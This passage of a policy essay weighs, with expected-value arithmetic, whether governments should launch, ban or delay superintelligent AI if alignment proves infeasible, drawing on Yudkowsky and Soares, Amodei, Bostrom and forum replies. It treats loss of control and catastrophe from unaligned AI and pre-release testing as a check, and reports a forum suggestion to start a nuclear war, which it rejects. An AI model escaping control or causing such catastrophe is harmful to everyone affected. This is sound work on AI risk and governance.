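| The same, with life twice as good after a launch | Launch | Launch | Never | Never | Never |

With discounting alone, never launching is already the best choice at a risk of 50%, which is not an extreme case. If that risk falls by even 0.1% of its value each year, the best choice in the discounted model is to launch after 142 years, when almost everyone alive today would be dead.

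### Why bad news can reverse the choice

The running example assumes that launching carries a 30% risk whether or not alignment is tractable. The real risk is probably higher if alignment is infeasible, because faults researchers could never correct would still be there at launch.

Suppose a government thinks alignment is 50% likely to be feasible. Launching now carries a 10% risk if alignment is feasible and a 50% risk if it isn't. The average risk is 30%, so launching is worth 70 and is better than abstaining. If the government then learns that alignment is infeasible, launching is worth only 50, so the government should abstain. If it learns that alignment is feasible, launching is worth 90.

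Finding out first therefore gives an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75, a gain of 5. If the risk were 30% either way, the government would launch regardless of what it learned, so learning the answer wouldn't improve this choice. A government that treated infeasibility only as a reason to stop wasting time would launch when launching was most dangerous.

A finding that alignment is infeasible might also come late. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until developers had built very powerful systems. It said people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence that they weren't. If safety turned out to be almost, but not completely, unsolvable, the response could be to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

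### The case for prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on developing more advanced AI, but they don't think alignment is impossible. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the problem does not look "fundamentally unsolvable". They think people are nowhere near solving it and are bad at telling whether they have solved it. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they were about to turn lead into gold.

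Yudkowsky made a similar point in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He did not claim that any of the difficulties on it would defeat human science given 100 years and unlimited retries. He worries that people will have much less time and only one try.

Their case for a ban therefore rests on alignment being infeasible in the time available, and they want the ban to end eventually. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they reject the choice between racing ahead and permanently giving up advanced technology. They expect someone would eventually get around any ban, and they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars.

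Their preferred solution is to use biotechnology to make some people considerably more intelligent than Einstein, then give them years or decades to work on alignment. They are unsure whether this would work and recommend trying other approaches too. They insist that the ban come first, because enhanced researchers could not win a race against today's AI companies.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) uses a reversal test to defend enhancing human intelligence. tsvibt argues that making people less intelligent would not make humanity safer, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest possible. This is a reasonable argument for investigating enhancement, but more intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner, so the plan depends heavily on the ban holding in the meantime.

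The earlier break-even figures leave out an advantage of a temporary ban. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk, so a government would rather abstain. It funds five years of research, and if alignment is tractable, the risk falls by two-thirds, to about 17%. Launching then is worth 83 − 5 = 78. If the research fails, the government never launches and still has 60. It would not have launched anyway, so it loses only the research budget, and even a small chance of success is worth pursuing. In the running example, a government that would launch after a failed delay needed a 25% chance of success to justify the delay.

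The danger is that researchers may convince themselves they have solved alignment when they have not. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that alignment is tractable, and that researchers would recognise a real solution. If there is no real solution but they believe they have one, the government will launch after five years at a 50% risk, for a value of 45. If the chance of that mistake is above about 14%, the government would do better to rule out launching altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about researchers' judgement therefore matter as much as their doubts about the research.

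### Objections to abstaining

Many people think abstention is unattainable. According to Haggstrom, Amodei insists in *The Adolescence of Technology* that pushing ahead with AI capabilities is the only option. Amodei has since said Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible, but that decision would not bind other companies.

The forum post *What would we do if alignment were futile?* was written before ChatGPT appeared, and its author no longer endorses it. It assumes that developers will soon build AI as capable as people and that nobody will know how to align it by then. It proposes spending far more on alignment and slowing AI down. The author guesses that the world was spending $100 million a year on alignment and that progress grows with the square root of spending. If so, spending $2 billion a year would make research about 4.5 times as fast and fit 22 years of progress into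 five.

If alignment is impossible in principle, rather than just too late to achieve, only the proposals for slowing AI down are still useful. They include export controls, public pressure and, at the extreme, sanctions and military threats like those the United States uses against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Readers doubted that governments would cooperate. One would have supported closing the major chip factories and confiscating games consoles if any AI would destroy the world, but thought governments might not coordinate even if godlike aliens ordered them to. Another expected governments to act only after a shock on the scale of the 11 September attacks. These replies may be too pessimistic, since governments now discuss AI risks much more seriously than they did. But the major powers still haven't agreed to stop.

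In a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), Matthew Barnett thinks AI developers race mainly because they disagree about the risks and benefits. His reason is that extinction would kill the developers too, whereas in an ordinary race to exploit a shared resource, each competitor gains by cheating while others bear the harm. If he is right, convincing evidence that alignment was infeasible and a launch would probably be fatal might persuade many developers to stop voluntarily.

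But the evidence would have to persuade almost all of them, and people who agree on *p* can still disagree about *N*. Some might also launch because they expect a more reckless rival to do so. Suppose there is a 50% chance that abstention fails and a rival launches at a 70% risk. Abstaining is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 instead of 60, so the tolerable risk rises from 40% to 55%. A government whose own launch carries a 50% risk should now launch. If the rival's launch would also carry a 50% risk, abstaining is worth 55, so it is still better. The argument that someone else will launch anyway is therefore good only if that launch is likely enough and dangerous enough.

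Another objection, which Bostrom makes by comparison with surgery, is that abstaining would let too many people die. One of his forum readers replied that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This reply is strong against counting only the people alive now, but weaker against someone who gives future generations some weight and thinks the risk is modest.

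*Bostrom Goes Unheard* prefers never building such a machine to a very high chance that humanity soon disappears. Many people would probably agree, but that doesn't settle what to do if the risk is 20% or 30%.

Talk of prohibition may also do harm. One contributor to the discussion in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who puts the existential risk from AI at 1–10%, fears that people will decide a decades-long ban will never happen and give up on safety altogether. People might also neglect easier ways to reduce the risk.

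### Options between launching and abstaining

Developers could build AI that is useful but limited. Sharpe describes a proposal by Anthony Aguirre to avoid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but allow systems with one or two of these. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that a ban could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone.

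Limited AI would make abstaining from superintelligence more attractive. If it could provide enough medicine and economic growth to raise *N* from 60 to 75, the tolerable risk would fall from 40% to 25%, and the government facing a 30% risk should no longer launch. But keeping the systems limited would be difficult, because developers already sell general models that work on their own for long periods and would have to give up some of that business.

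A government could also allow powerful systems but control their release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test the largest models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, much as regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei adds that AI may later become more like nuclear material than aircraft and need stricter rules.

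If alignment were infeasible and the tests were good, a rule requiring AI systems to pass safety tests before release would work as a ban on sufficiently powerful systems, because none would pass. No one would have to prove infeasibility first. If the tests were poor, a system that could cause a catastrophe might pass. The rule would also do little to prevent a system from causing harm before its release.

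Money that alignment research can't use well could go to other safety work. Sharpe mentions the programmer Vitalik Buterin's proposal to focus on technologies that help people defend themselves. If better software security and protection against engineered viruses cut the catastrophe risk from 30% to 26% without a delay, they would be worth 4, whereas a hopeless alignment programme would be worth nothing. These defences are probably more useful against criminals and moderately capable AI than against a superintelligence that could find ways around them.

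### How much proof to demand

To abstain from a launch, a government needs good reason to think that the risk is above the tolerable level and won't fall below it in time, but it doesn't need proof that alignment is impossible. Even with such proof, a launch would require separate evidence that an unaligned system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a government is certain that alignment is infeasible but thinks launching is equally likely to carry a 20% or a 60% risk. The average risk is 40%, so launching has an expected value of 60, the same as abstaining. If the government could learn the true risk, it would launch at 20% and abstain at 60%, for an expected value of 70. Each year of waiting lowers the value by 1 only if the government launches in the end, so it would be worth waiting up to 20 years for the answer. Delay can therefore be useful even when alignment research is hopeless,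 provided that other research can measure the danger.

Because a launch is harder to undo than a delay, the government should demand stronger evidence before launching than before abstaining for another year.

History gives little reason to be confident that alignment is possible or that it is impossible. *The Control Problem* argues that prominent researchers' assurances don't establish that alignment is possible in principle. It cites the mathematician David Hilbert, who declared "We must know. We will know!" when Kurt Gödel had already found a theorem that undermined his programme. But it also acknowledges that flying machines once seemed impossible. A reader of the futility post made the same point using SpaceX's Starship rocket, which he would have given a 2% chance ten years earlier.

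Another reader's comment on that post shows how dangerous it could be to conclude wrongly that alignment is infeasible. He argued that anyone who was sure of doom and cared only about consequences should try to start a nuclear war between the United States and China. Someone replied that this would only postpone the problem and probably leave civilisation less able to solve it. No forecast of failure is reliable enough to justify such an act.

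Researchers who conclude that alignment is infeasible should at least specify whether they mean that it can never be achieved or that it can't be achieved in time. To support the first claim, they would need a proof that covers the kinds of system developers could build. The second would require several well-funded and different research programmes to fail, and independent reviewers to agree that more time was unlikely to help.

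The government could then impose a ban for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and look at the evidence again before renewing it. Reasons to end the ban would include a real advance in alignment or strong evidence that unaligned systems were much less dangerous than feared.
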